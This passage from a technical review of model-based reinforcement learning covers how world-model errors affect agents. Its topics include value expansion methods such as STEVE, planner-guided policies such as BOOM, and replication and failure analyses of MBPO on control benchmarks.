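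| Agent | Original policy | New policy trained in the frozen model |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 |

Four of the agents had learned to win almost every point, but no new policy trained in their models learned to win. Lu and colleagues repeated the test across the 26 games for every agent except DIAMOND, which needed too much compute. The new policy did worse than the original in 22 or 23 games for three of the agents and in all 26 for STORM. They trained each agent only once, but a drop this large in so many games is unlikely to be chance.

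They also let an independent Pong player, trained in the real game, act inside each model. The ball or paddle sometimes vanished, and the ball changed direction for no reason. When each agent's own policy acted in its model, the video looked consistent. The agent's policy and model had adapted to each other, so the errors were in states that policy didn't visit. Chen and colleagues' passive agents failed for a related reason, because they visited states where their models had little data.

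Part of the problem is that the ball covers so few pixels that a model can lose it with almost no increase in average image error. Lu and colleagues added a penalty for errors in the ball's region and retrained the models on a fixed set of 100,000 steps recorded by DIAMOND. Policies trained on images from these models improved by 6 to 12 points for four of the five designs. The best policy still averaged −1.0, losing slightly more points than it won.

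Lu and colleagues suggest that the original agents could learn to play so well because the model need not reliably simulate the whole game. It may only need to produce extra practice close to what the current policy is doing, while new real data keep correcting the model. To test this, they froze the models partway through training and let the policies go on learning. DreamerV3 and DIAMOND got worse, as did TWISTER to a lesser extent, which supports the explanation. STORM showed no clear pattern, and Simulus did not get worse, so its policy did not depend on the later corrections.

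## Online experiments that mix value estimates or policies

MBPO and similar agents use a world model to produce extra training data. Other agents use the model more narrowly, either to look a few steps ahead and give the critic better estimates to learn from, or to find actions for the policy to copy. In either case, the designer has to decide how far the agent should rely on the model while the model is still poor.

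### Looking ahead before using the critic

A critic learns by moving its estimates towards targets. Write Q(s) for its estimate for state s. After a real step from s to s′ with reward r, the ordinary target for the value of that step is

T₀ = r + γQ(s′).

Early in training this is mostly guesswork, because Q(s′) comes from the same unfinished critic. Value expansion replaces part of the guess with the world model's predictions. The agent imagines h steps from s′ under its current policy, adds up the predicted rewards r̂₁ to r̂ₕ, and uses the critic only for ŝₕ, the state where the rollout ends:

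Tₕ = r + γr̂₁ + … + γʰr̂ₕ + γʰ⁺¹Q(ŝₕ).

Suppose the policy in the eleven-cell corridor always steps right, the critic starts at zero everywhere, and the agent updates it after each full pass over the recorded steps. With T₀, positive values spread back one cell per pass and reach cell 0 on the tenth pass. With four imagined steps, they spread back five cells per pass and reach cell 0 on the second.

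Feinberg, Wan and colleagues (2018), in *Model-Based Value Expansion for Efficient Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the fixed-depth version, in which h is the same for every transition. They prove that the average squared error of the h-step estimate is at most

c₁²ε² + (1 + c₂ε)γ²ʰ × (the critic's squared error at the end of the rollouts),

where ε bounds the model's error in predicting states along the rollout, and c₁ and c₂ depend on how sharply rewards and values change between neighbouring states. With a perfect model, γ = 0.99 and ten steps, the squared error falls by 18%.

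The critic's error in this bound is its error on imagined states, which can be larger than its error on stored ones. The critic trains on states that earlier policies reached, but value expansion uses its estimates for states that the current policy would reach. Feinberg and colleagues therefore also train the critic on the imagined states, using the rest of the rollout to compute the targets. They tested this on a simulated cheetah, with the true simulator as the model so that there was no model error. With this extra training, deeper rollouts kept helping, though by less each time, whereas without it performance fell beyond a certain depth.

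Feinberg and colleagues used learned models to add value expansion to DDPG, a model-free method that trains a critic and a deterministic policy. They ran each method four times on three simulated robots, and value expansion learned faster than DDPG. It also beat a method that stored imagined transitions as extra training data. They used ten imagined steps for a cheetah and a swimmer but only three for a walking robot, because the model predicted its movements badly. The gain was smaller on the walking robot. They also gave the agent the true reward function.

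### Weighting horizons by their variance

Buckman, Hafner and colleagues (2018), in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Ensemble Value Expansion*, avoid choosing a single depth. Their method, STEVE, averages the targets for all horizons up to a maximum and sets new weights for every transition:

1. Train four world models, four reward predictors and four critics, each from different starting weights and on different samples of the data.
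2. For each real transition, compute every target with every combination of these networks, which gives up to 64 versions of each.
3. Take the mean and the variance of the versions at each horizon.
4. Average the means, weighting each by one over its variance.

Suppose that T₀, T₁ and T₂ have means of 10, 14 and 20 and variances of 4, 1 and 16. The weights are ¼, 1 and 1/16, and the combined target is (2.5 + 14 + 1.25)/1.3125, or about 13.5. T₁ has 76% of the weight because the networks' estimates of it differ least.

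The Dreamer systems also combine horizons, but with fixed weights. In their λ-return, the shortest horizon has a weight of 1 − λ, each longer one has λ times the weight before it, and the longest gets the remainder. With Dreamer's usual λ of 0.95, the three estimates above would combine to 19.2, because the longest and noisiest one gets 90% of the weight. Over 15 imagined steps, the longest horizon gets 49%. Buckman and colleagues note that these weights match theirs only when uncertainty grows exponentially with the horizon. Using a λ of 0.95 amounts to assuming that the variance grows by about 5% with each imagined step, in every state and at every stage of training.

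The expected squared error of a weighted average is its variance plus the square of its bias, or average error. If the candidate targets were unbiased and independent, weighting each in inverse proportion to its variance would minimize the squared error. But an untrained critic makes the targets biased, and they aren't independent because they share networks and imagined steps. Buckman and colleagues found no reliable way to estimate the bias and left it out.

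Buckman and colleagues showed the benefit of the weights in a small experiment on a chain of 101 states with a single action, where the agent only has to estimate values. With a perfect model, fixed-depth expansion and STEVE both needed about a fifth as many samples as ordinary learning. When they made the model jump to a random state 10% of the time, fixed-depth expansion diverged, while STEVE still found the right values about twice as fast as ordinary learning.

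The STEVE experiments used simulated robots. Every agent started with 100,000 steps of random actions, and each experiment was run four times. STEVE matched or beat DDPG and fixed-depth expansion on every task. On the hardest tasks, including controlling a full humanoid, it was the only method that learned much within 5 million steps. When STEVE's weights were replaced with equal ones, or with fixed weights for λ = 0.25 or 0.75, the agent learned quickly at first and then fell behind plain DDPG, though these ablations were run only twice each.

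Buckman and colleagues also tracked the share of weight given to targets with at least one imagined step. On most tasks the share stayed near 50%. On Swimmer, the simplest task, it fell gradually as the critic improved. On Humanoid it dropped to almost zero soon after training began because the model was poor.

The Humanoid result shows that STEVE can fall back on real data, but it makes STEVE's gain on that task harder to explain. Imagined rollouts that carry almost no weight can't account for much of the gain, although longer rollouts did help. Averaging four critics may have contributed, and Buckman and colleagues later found signs that STEVE makes the critic overestimate less. They list no ablation that keeps the four critics but drops the model.

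### Can an agent trust the variances early in training?

Like WIMLE's weights, STEVE's variances are least reliable at the start of training, when the networks have all learned from the same few transitions and may give similar wrong estimates.

New critics are an extreme case, because networks often start with outputs near zero. Suppose a robot earns 1 on every step, so that the real value is far above 1, and four new critics estimate it at 0.1, −0.1, 0.2 and 0. T₀ is then about 1.05, with a variance of only 0.0125. A three-step rollout that predicts the rewards correctly gives a target of about 4, and its variance might be 0.25. The weights are 80 and 4, so the combined target is about 1.2. STEVE would therefore rely mostly on the critics before they have learned anything. This mainly delays learning, since a model-free agent starts from the same place and real rewards gradually correct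 its critic.

The weights can also shift in the opposite direction. Jeong, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Conservative Bayesian Model-Based Value Expansion for Offline Policy Optimization*, used similar weights for agents that learn from a fixed dataset. On data from a one-legged robot that moved at random, their method relied on long imagined rollouts at first and on shorter ones as the critic improved. Unlike an online agent, an offline agent can train its model on the whole dataset before the critic starts learning, so the model starts out more reliable than the critic.

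Jeong and colleagues found that the plain weighted average overestimated values, and the estimates then grew without limit. Because pessimism is safer offline, they use a lower bound, the average minus a multiple of its standard deviation. In the example above, the combined estimate of 13.5 has a standard deviation of 0.87, so a bound two standard deviations lower would be 11.8.

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) reports that a model's uncertainty correlates with its prediction error. Its method stops an imagined rollout when the uncertainty passes a threshold based on the recorded data, which only requires the uncertainties to rank predictions by error roughly correctly. STEVE also requires disagreement among models and disagreement among critics to be on the same scale, because it compares the two.

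In *Beyond Policy Alignment*, Boyalakuntla, Liu and Boularias (2026) lower a plan's score when their critics disagree about the value of its final state. They describe this disagreement as a proxy for error, not a calibrated estimate of it. WM-PPO, a method for language agents, instead uses real outcomes to calibrate how much it relies on the world model.

### How much a better model helps

In *Diminishing Return of Value Expansion Methods*, Palenicek, Lutter and colleagues (2024) tested how much value expansion would gain from a perfect model. They used the simulator as the model on five control tasks, with horizons from 0 to 30 steps and nine runs per setting. Each extra step helped less than the one before, and there was no consistent gain beyond about five steps. The perfect model improved final performance by at most about 20% over either a learned model or no model. On four miniature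 Atari games, the perfect model did not help.

Part of the explanation is that the critic's own estimates were already about right on average, since the average target hardly changed with the horizon. Longer rollouts made the targets noisier, but removing the noise did not change the pattern. Palenicek and colleagues also tried using the rollouts to improve the policy directly, by calculating how a change in its actions would change the predicted reward. These calculations became unstable at long horizons, even with the perfect model.

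The same experiments also tested Retrace, a model-free method that builds multi-step targets from recorded trajectories. It learned about as fast as value expansion with a learned model and took as little as one fifteenth of the computing time. The experiments used tasks that reward the agent throughout, and the results do not show that poor models are harmless.

When the data come from a weak policy, Retrace can lose most of its lookahead, because it gives less weight to later steps of a trajectory when the current policy would probably have acted differently. If the current policy is half as likely as the policy that collected the data to take each recorded action, the weight after five steps is 1/32. A world model avoids this problem because the current policy chooses the imagined actions.

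*Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026) compared multi-step targets from recorded trajectories with targets from a model, using fixed datasets. The recorded trajectories worked better overall. On noisy datasets, whose trajectories were far from optimal, model-based methods consistently did better than model-free ones. But in a giant maze that a simulated humanoid has to cross, recorded trajectories worked much better, probably because the humanoid's movements are hard to model. So when the data come from a weak policy, targets from a model can work better than targets from the recorded trajectories, provided the environment is simple enough to model from those data.

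Long tasks may also gain more from lookahead than Palenicek and colleagues' tests suggest. With short rollouts, every target depends heavily on the critic, and according to *Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks* (2025), the resulting errors accumulate over a long task. The paper's method predicts the result of a whole block of actions at once, so it needs fewer predictions. If each prediction had a 2% chance of being bad, as in the MBPO example, 87% of rollouts with 100 single-step predictions would fail, compared with 18% of rollouts with ten predictions of ten steps each. Longer predictions are harder, so the real advantage would be smaller.

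A later version, *MAC-v2* (2026), kept improving on a puzzle task as its rollouts grew from 10 to 50 to 100 steps. Two other methods gained much less from longer horizons. These experiments used fixed datasets, so it is not clear whether long rollouts would help an agent whose model is still changing.

### Small steps and shared control

An agent can also mix policies. Kakade and Langford (2002) proposed conservative policy iteration, in which the agent moves only a small way from its old policy π towards a candidate π′. On each step, the new policy follows π′ with probability α and π otherwise. A simplified form of their guarantee is

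V(new) − V(π) ≥ αA/(1 − γ) − 2α²γε/(1 − γ)².

Here A is the average advantage of the candidate's actions over the old policy's in the states that π visits, and ε is the size of the largest advantage or disadvantage in any state. The gain grows with α, while the possible harm from ending up in unfamiliar states grows with α². If γ = 0.9, A = 0.1 and ε = 0.5, the best α is about 0.006 and the guaranteed gain is about 0.003. Doubling that α reduces the guaranteed gain to zero.

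Small steps also suit a learned model. In MBPO's bound, ε_π measures how far the new policy has moved from the one that collected the data. It can't exceed the mixing weight α, so the model is used close to states it has seen. But the guarantee depends on a correct estimate of the advantage A. If a poor model supplies that estimate, even a small step may make the policy worse.

In the original form of DAgger, which Ross and Bagnell later adapted to collect data for models, an expert controls each step with probability β, and otherwise the learner does. After each round, the expert labels every visited state with the action it would have taken, and the learner trains on all the labels so far. If β starts at 1 and halves each round, the expert controls less than 1% of steps by the eighth round. The expert keeps the early rounds in sensible states, and later rounds reach the states that the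 learner's mistakes lead to. An agent without an expert needs another source of actions to imitate.

### BOOM: a planner as the expert

In Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrap Off-policy with World Model*, a planner takes the expert's role. Their agent, BOOM, builds on TD-MPC2, which trains a world model, a critic and a policy together and uses a planner to choose its actions. BOOM works as follows:

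1. Take 5,000 random steps and train the model and critic on them.
2. Before every later step, consider 512 sequences of three actions. The policy proposes 24 of them, and the rest are random samples.
3. Score each sequence by its predicted rewards plus the critic's estimate at the end, then shift the sampling towards the best 64. Repeat this six or eight times and take the first action of the resulting plan.
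4. Store the real transition and update the model and critic.
5. Update the policy so that it prefers actions the critic rates highly and also resembles the planner.

The policy's resemblance to the planner matters because the critic's targets use the policy's next action, while the planner collects the data. If the policy's actions differ from the planner's, the critic has to estimate values for actions that are not in the data, and it tends to overestimate them.

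BOOM adds an alignment loss, −log π(a|s), which falls as the policy becomes more likely to choose the planner's stored action. Each action's weight in the loss is proportional to the exponential of the critic's estimate of its value. If a batch contained two actions with estimates of 5 and 3, they would get 88% and 12% of the weight. Once the critic can tell good actions from poor ones, this weighting reduces the influence of poor actions from early planning.

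Zhan and colleagues compared BOOM with four other agents on 14 simulated movement tasks, with three runs each. Seven tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite use a dog or a humanoid, and seven from HumanoidBench use a humanoid robot with hands. One of the other agents, BMPC, trains its policy only by copying the planner. The table gives the average total reward per episode, which has a maximum of roughly 1,000.

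| Agent | Control Suite | HumanoidBench |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | 58.8 | 68.5 |
| DreamerV3, 2 million iterations | 87.9 | 233.0 |
| DreamerV3, 10 million iterations | 269.0 | 555.6 |
| TD-MPC2 | 745.6 | 338.8 |
| BMPC | 835.8 | 511.7 |
| BOOM | 877.7 | 820.6 |

BOOM had the highest average on all 14 tasks, and Zhan and colleagues report that it also learned faster. They ran their ablations only on the dog-running task. Weighting the planner's actions by the critic's estimates sped up learning and improved the final result. Their alignment loss also worked better than its reverse form, which penalises the policy for actions the planner would be unlikely to take. Making the loss ten times stronger or weaker made little difference. The loss's default strength per action dimension is 20 times greater on HumanoidBench than on the Control Suite, so the two sets of results used different settings.

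The paper also proves that a policy close to the planner earns nearly as much reward as the planner. The proof assumes that the two visit nearly the same states at every step. Similar actions alone do not ensure this, because small differences can lead to different states over time.

Later runs by Boyalakuntla and colleagues support some of these results. BOOM beat BMPC on 10 of 13 HumanoidBench tasks, but BMPC won on three of four Control Suite tasks. TD-M(PC)², a similar agent that uses the reverse form of alignment, beat BOOM on 7 of the 13 HumanoidBench tasks. BOOM's loss may therefore have an advantage only on the dog. Keeping the policy close to the planner seems to matter more than the choice of loss.

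### A planner that depends on a poor critic

The planner looks only three steps ahead. If the reward is 1 on every step and γ is 0.99, the three predicted rewards make up about 3% of the discounted return, and the critic's estimate makes up the other 97%. A planner that starts with a bad critic may therefore be a poor expert.

Ye and Elsheikh (2026), in *DPMPC*, compared critics' estimates with the rewards that followed on a HumanoidBench running task, averaging over three runs. BOOM's error was 69% after 400,000 steps, 59% after 1.2 million and 29% after 2 million. BMPC's error was 82%, 55% and 76% at the same points. BOOM's agent kept improving even though its critic was very inaccurate for more than half of this period. A planner only has to rank plans correctly, and it can still do so when the estimates are all too high or too low by a similar amount.

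Ye and Elsheikh attribute part of the remaining error to the shape of the policy. From the same position, the planner may go left around a pole on one run and right on another. A policy that samples from a bell curve around a single action can end up aimed at the pole if it copies both plans. Their agent's policy is a diffusion model, which can represent both routes, and its critic was more accurate than those of the agents with bell-curve policies.

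Planning can also reduce pessimistic errors that ordinary training does not correct. *Dream-MPC* (2026) tested the critics of two versions of TD-MPC2 on episodes from a much stronger agent, again with the running dog. The critic trained without the planner gave every episode almost the same low value, apparently because its agent had never achieved better results. The critic trained with the planner still underestimated the stronger agent, but by much less. The planner's random samples had led its agent to try actions that the policy would not have proposed.

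The policy can also start copying too soon. Boyalakuntla and colleagues added to TD-M(PC)² a second imitation loss that favours the planner's actions from episodes with high real rewards. They started it after either 200,000 or 750,000 of 3 million steps and compared the two on six tasks. Waiting longer raised the average reward from 855 to 971 on crawling and from 635 to 805 on a hard sitting task, but lowered it from 466 to 414 on jumping hurdles. Walking and a maze hardly changed. Each setting had three runs, which differed widely, so the results are too noisy to identify the best time to start, but they suggest that an agent can lose reward by copying a planner that is still weak.

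### Falling back when the model is poor

If the model's predictions are useless, as they may be at the start of training, fixed-depth expansion gives the critic bad targets, because only the first reward in each target is real. A warm-up reduces the problem, and Feinberg and colleagues collected 10,000 real steps before training the policy. But the depth stays the same even if the model is still poor afterwards.

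Dreamer's λ-return has no model-free target to use when the world model is poor. Even its shortest horizon uses a predicted reward and a predicted state, and the critic was also trained on predictions. Lowering λ would put more weight on the critic without adding real transitions.

STEVE is the safest of the value schemes because T₀ uses the real reward and the real next state. If T₀ has a variance of 4 and the only other candidate, a one-step rollout from a bad model, has a variance of 400, T₀ gets 99% of the weight and the agent learns almost exactly as it would without a model. The weighting protects the agent only if the models disagree where they are wrong.

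Conservative policy iteration limits the damage from a bad candidate policy if the agent estimates that policy's advantage from real data. DAgger relies on an expert, so it is safe only for an agent that has one.

BOOM has only a partial fallback when its model is poor. Its critic learns from real rewards, and its policy follows the critic as well as the planner, so both can keep learning. But the planner still chooses every action after the warm-up, and the policy's 24 proposals offer little protection because the planner ranks them with the same model. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that BOOM needs a reasonably accurate model throughout training and suggest that future versions account for uncertainty.

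Falling back on model-free learning also does not improve exploration. If an agent has never recorded a reward and its critic starts at zero, the targets are zero at every horizon, and so is any weighted average of them.

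## Replications and failure analyses

MBPO has no fallback like STEVE's, because imagined transitions make up 95% of every training batch however poor the model is. This did no harm on the simulated robots in the original experiments, where a weak starting policy improved quickly. *Stealing That Free Lunch*, by Brett Barkley and David Fridovich-Keil, tested MBPO on more tasks. They had to rewrite the code first, because they estimated that the original would need more than 100 days on a graphics processor to run six of the tasks. Their version took about four days.

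### One method on two sets of robots

Two researchers compared MBPO, with one-step rollouts, to SAC, the model-free method it builds on. They ran each agent six times per task. Six tasks came from OpenAI Gym, where MBPO was known to do well, and fifteen came from the DeepMind Control Suite. Both collections use the same physics simulator and contain similar bodies, such as a walker and a humanoid.

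In Gym, MBPO matched or beat SAC on all six tasks. In the Control Suite, it did no better than its random initial policy on seven of the fifteen tasks: three with a humanoid, two with a four-legged robot and two with a one-legged hopper. (The first paper's text counts six such tasks, and the follow-up counts seven.) Aligned Latent Models (ALM), a second Dyna-style method, compresses its observations, builds on DDPG instead of SAC, and explores by adding noise to its actions. It also made no progress on the six Control Suite tasks that the first paper examined most closely, but it learned well when its policy trained only on real transitions.

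SAC learned these tasks even though its first data came from an equally weak policy. So the weak policy's data were not too poor to learn from, and the imagined data must have caused the failures. Some agents with a world model also do well on these tasks. On humanoid-stand, Boyalakuntla and colleagues measured average rewards of 637 for TD-MPC2 and 955 for BMPC, but only 5 for DreamerV3.

Barkley and Fridovich-Keil also varied the share of imagined data in each batch from zero, which is SAC, to MBPO's 95%. On both tasks they tried, the final reward fell as the share rose, and on humanoid-stand even a small share reduced it severely. Lai and colleagues, by contrast, recommend relying on imagined data early in training. The difference is probably due to model quality. In Gym, the models' error on stored transitions settled well below 25% of the size of the true values. On the failing Control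 Suite tasks it stayed above 25%, and on the hopper tasks above 100%, which is worse than predicting zero for everything.

### Explanations that fell short

The first study tried several remedies without finding one that worked across tasks.

| Change to MBPO | Result |
|---|---|
| 174 other combinations of settings (441 runs on two tasks) | No consistent improvement |
| Layer normalisation, which limits extreme outputs, in the critic | Less extreme estimates, but still no consistent gain over SAC |
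| Resetting the world model every 20,000 steps | No visible difference |
| Resetting the policy and critic every 20,000 steps | Better than ordinary SAC on the four-legged robot and some progress on humanoid-walk, but none on the other tasks shown |
| Replacing the model with the real simulator | Progress where the learned model had failed, but no consistent advantage over SAC on four of six tasks |

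The resets did not rescue the case for imagined data either, because SAC with the same resets beat MBPO with resets on most tasks.

The test with a perfect model is the most informative. From any recorded state, the perfect model gives the true result of any action, including actions the agent has never tried, so it removes both fitting errors and gaps in the data about actions. The policy began to improve with this model, so the learned model's errors must have been part of the problem. But even with perfect one-step predictions, the agent did no better than SAC, so it must also have some other weakness, which the first study did not identify.

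### How a mismatch of scale stalls the loop

Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2025), in *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL*, traced most of the failures to two choices in how MBPO trains its model. The first sets off a chain:

1. The model learns to predict the change in the state and the reward together, with one loss. MBPO rescales the model's inputs to a common range but not its outputs, and in the Control Suite the rewards are small compared with the state changes.
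2. Errors in the state dominate the loss, so the model hardly learns the reward and predicts values near zero.
3. Most of the critic's training data are imagined, so the critic learns that every action leads to almost no reward.
4. The policy gets no useful guidance from the critic and explores less.
5. The new real data are no better than the old, and the next fit repeats the error.

A simplified calculation shows how strong the first effect can be. Suppose the loss is the squared error, a joint's speed has a standard deviation of 10, and the reward has a standard deviation of 0.1. A model that explains 99% of the variance in speed still has an error of 0.01 × 10² = 1, while ignoring the reward adds only 0.1² = 0.01. Removing the remaining speed error therefore reduces the loss a hundred times as much as learning the reward.

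To test whether poor data caused the model's reward errors, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil trained three SAC agents on humanoid-stand and took the stored data of the most successful one. They fed these data gradually to MBPO's model, as if its own agent were collecting them. The data contained plenty of reward, but the model still predicted rewards close to zero. When they rescaled the model's outputs, the reward error almost disappeared. In a normal run with the same change, the critic's estimates rose and the policy improved on a task where it had never improved before.

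In the corridor, new data corrected only the errors about actions the agent tried. Here the model was wrong even about transitions it had already stored, because its training loss gave them so little weight. More data of the same kind would not have helped. The evidence for the first three steps of the chain is strong, but the loss of exploration is inferred from the recovery after the repair.

The second choice is that MBPO's model predicts the change s′ − s, with a variance that expresses its uncertainty. Most variables change slowly, so the change is usually easier to learn than the next state. But on humanoid-stand, the predicted variance was far higher than on Gym's walker, which made the imagined next states unreliable. Predicting s′ directly reduced the variance sharply. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil suggest that predicting changes can amplify small errors in unstable systems, but they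 show the variance for only one run per setting, so this part of the diagnosis is less certain.

The first repair is to rescale the next state and the reward separately, using their averages and standard deviations in the stored data. The second is to predict the next state instead of the change in state. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil tested every combination on all seven tasks, with three runs each. Rescaling alone improved results modestly, and direct prediction alone left the policy close to random. With both, MBPO beat SAC on the three humanoid tasks and the two four-legged ones, and it kept its good results in Gym.

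The repaired agent still failed on the two hopper tasks. Their observations include a contact sensor whose reading jumps when the foot lands. A model that predicts a single bell curve represents such jumps badly. Without the sensor, the agent matched SAC on hopper-stand but not on hopper-hop, so at least one cause of the failures remains unknown.

### Why uncertainty filters let the errors through

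Barkley and Fridovich-Keil tested two methods that filter out predictions on which the models disagree, which is meant to protect the policy from a bad model. On humanoid-stand, both methods stayed at the level of a random policy, and both recovered when they used the repaired model. M2AC keeps the half of the imagined transitions on which the models agree most, and lowers the predicted reward of each in proportion to the remaining disagreement. MACURA rejects any transition whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold, so it can in principle reject them all.

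Like WIMLE's weights, these filters miss errors that all the models share. MBPO's seven models were all trained with the same loss and had the same mismatch of scales, so they could all predict a reward near zero. M2AC's penalty then lowered rewards that were already too low.

The settings also made the filters lenient. M2AC always admits half of the candidates. MACURA's threshold was five times a running average of the 95th percentile of the candidates' uncertainty, so nearly everything passed unless the uncertainty suddenly rose. MACURA's designers used the same multiplier for Gym's humanoid. A much stricter filter might have prevented the collapse by leaving the agent to learn from real data, but then the model would have contributed nothing.

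### Lower error without higher reward

*Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) described the more general problem. The model is trained to predict accurately, but the agent needs it to rank actions by reward, and training for accuracy does not guarantee good rankings. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a small model that uses its capacity on the background of an image, much as the Pong models lost track of the ball. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) still lists the mismatch as a limitation of model-based methods.

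Lambert and colleagues trained 1,000 models of a cartpole (a pole balanced on a moving cart) and 2,400 models of a simulated cheetah. They ran a planner with each model and compared the planner's reward with the model's likelihood, a measure of how well it predicts recorded transitions. Higher likelihood tended to go with higher reward on expert data, but there was no clear trend on data covering the whole range of states.

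In one experiment, researchers took a cartpole model with which the planner earned a reward of 176 and searched for small changes to the model's last layer, about 1% of its parameters, that would lower the reward without worsening the predictions. The reward fell to 98 while the likelihood rose slightly. This shows that a model can predict equally well and still lead to a lower reward, but it doesn't show that ordinary training often produces such models.

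In another experiment, they started cartpole learning with between 20 and 2,000 short random rollouts, all from the same position. The largest sets slowed later learning somewhat, because the model had to fit many transitions that had little to do with balancing the pole. Giving more weight to data near an expert's path helped when data were scarce, but an agent that starts with a weak policy doesn't know that path.

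Planning over long distances further weakens the link between a model's prediction accuracy and how well it plans. In *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, Singh (2026) reproduced LeWorldModel, a system that predicts compressed images and plans towards a goal image, in an environment with two rooms joined by a door. Singh compared three trained models whose one-step prediction errors differed by a factor of seven. For goals 25 frames away, the more accurate models planned better. For goals 100 frames away, the least accurate model planned best, and the other two finished farther from the goal than random actions did. Each model came from a single training run, so the ranking could change with more runs.

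Singh's best model reached 94% of the near goals but only 26% of the far ones. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) attributes this gap to the objective the planner optimises, not to the predictor's horizon, size or training. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) uses the real simulator as a perfect predictor on sixteen robot tasks to separate failures of the objective from failures of the predictor. The paper concludes that the model is a useful guide only if the imagined rollout ends near the target.

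### Overfitting to early experience

An agent that samples its stored data uniformly trains far more on its earliest transitions than on its latest. Suppose it takes 100,000 steps and draws one stored transition after each. On average, it will draw the i-th transition about ln(100,000/i) times, which is 4.6 times for the 1,000th transition and 0.1 times for the 90,000th. The early transitions come from the weakest policies, so the agent trains its model most on the states that matter least later on.

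*Transformer-based World Models Are Happy With 100k Interactions* (2023) samples new transitions more often than uniform replay would, and *Curious Replay for Model-based Adaptation* (2023) favours transitions that the model has seldom trained on or predicts badly. In *Hieros* (2023), balanced sampling improved scores considerably in the games Krull and Battle Zone but not in Freeway or Breakout. *When Does Non-Uniform Replay Matter in Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) points out that uniform sampling with larger batches or more updates per step can train on recent transitions as much as a biased scheme does.

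More updates also carry a risk. Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) found in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that agents can overfit to their first experiences and then fail to use later evidence. To counter this, they periodically reset part of the agent's network and let it relearn from the stored data.

In *Mind the Model, Not the Agent*, Qiao, Lyu and Li found that in MBPO the world model is more prone to primacy bias than the policy. On Gym's hopper, fitting the model twice as often as usual made little difference, but fitting it five or ten times as often reduced the reward significantly. The policy was less sensitive, and performance kept improving up to 40 policy updates per step. Resetting the policy and critic made MBPO worse. Resetting the last two hidden layers of the models every 20,000 steps brought large gains on three of four Gym tasks when the models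 trained ten times as often as usual. The same approach raised DreamerV2's score on 20 Control Suite tasks only slightly, from 762 to 783, and the margins of error overlapped.

One experiment tested whether a failed agent's data were good enough to learn from. It took the policy from a run that had failed because its models were trained too often, and used it instead of random play to collect the first data for a new run with the same settings. The new run learned much faster, ended with a higher reward and had more accurate models. So the failed agent's data were good enough to train a model, although its own model had not been able to learn from them. Part of the gain may be because even a poor trained policy collects better first data than a random one.

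Resetting part of an agent can help or harm, depending on which part has overfitted. Resetting the policy and critic helped MBPO on the Control Suite's four-legged robot but hurt it on Gym's hopper. Resetting the model did not help on the stalled Control Suite tasks, where the problem was the scale of the model's targets.

### High rewards from inaccurate models

The opposite case, a successful agent with a poor model, is also common. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) studied DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel on three simple tasks: swinging up a pendulum, swinging up a pole on a cart, and reaching a target with a two-joint arm. To measure latent rollout consistency, they started each model from a real observation, fed it the recorded actions for up to 30 steps, and compared the predicted compressed state with the one the model computes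 from the real observation at that point. A score of 100% is perfect, and 0% is no better than always predicting the average.

DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 could earn high rewards despite low scores, especially when they learned from images. On the cartpole task, TD-MPC2 scored 97.4% at ten steps when it received the true state and 29.6% when it received images, partly because a single image doesn't show speed. Supplying the true speeds raised the score to 80.8% but hardly changed the reward.

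The main test used recorded random actions, so the low scores might only have meant that it visited states a trained policy avoids. Lu and colleagues' Pong models had looked consistent under their own policies but broken down under another player. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider therefore repeated the test on trajectories from each model's own controller. The scores were no higher than in the main test, except for the image-based LeWorldModel on the reaching task, so most of these models were inaccurate even in the states their own controllers reached.

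The agents succeeded because the critic and policy compensated for the model's shortcomings. When Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider removed TD-MPC2's reward predictor, critic and policy and planned with the frozen model alone, the versions trained on true states still earned about 900 on the swing-up tasks with a long enough horizon, while the image-based versions reached only about 550 on the pendulum and 400 on the cartpole. Across 30 tasks learned by one large TD-MPC2 model, the researchers found no correlation between reward and consistency at 30 steps (−0.11).

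Replanning also hides errors. In *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026), replanning from new observations raised success in a maze from 77.1% to 91.0% with the same model and plan-scoring method. A stalled agent's poor long-horizon predictions are therefore weak evidence about why it stalled. The error that matters is in the quantities its critic learns from, at the horizon the agent uses.

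### Telling a stalled loop from a faulty implementation

By the end of a failed run, the two problems look alike, because the policy is poor, the data are narrow and the model is of little use in both. A few interventions can separate them:

| Test | Data too poor to start the loop | Fault in the model or its training |
|---|---|---|
| Turn off the imagined data | The model-free agent usually stalls too | The model-free agent learns |
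| Measure the model's error on stored transitions, with the reward separate | Low | High for at least one output |
| Train the model on a successful agent's data | The error falls in the states a good policy visits | The error stays high |
| Start from varied states or add exploration data | Learning begins | Little changes |

The humanoid-stand measurements indicate a fault on the first three tests. In the corridor with the untried jump, by contrast, the model fits every stored transition perfectly, and only a new action can improve the plan.

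No single test identifies the cause of a failure. A model-free agent can also stall because of its own settings, so its failure is weaker evidence than its success. A model that overfits early data can have a low average error on stored transitions but a high error on recent ones, so it helps to measure the two separately. Replacing the model with the simulator is a poor way to distinguish a badly fitted model from missing data on untried actions, because it corrects both problems.

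Critic estimates outside the possible range of returns are a warning sign that is easy to check. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, a policy's total discounted reward lies between 0 and 100. In the first Control Suite study, some of MBPO's critics gave estimates of around −100 million. A lack of rewarding data can explain estimates near zero, but not estimates this far below it.

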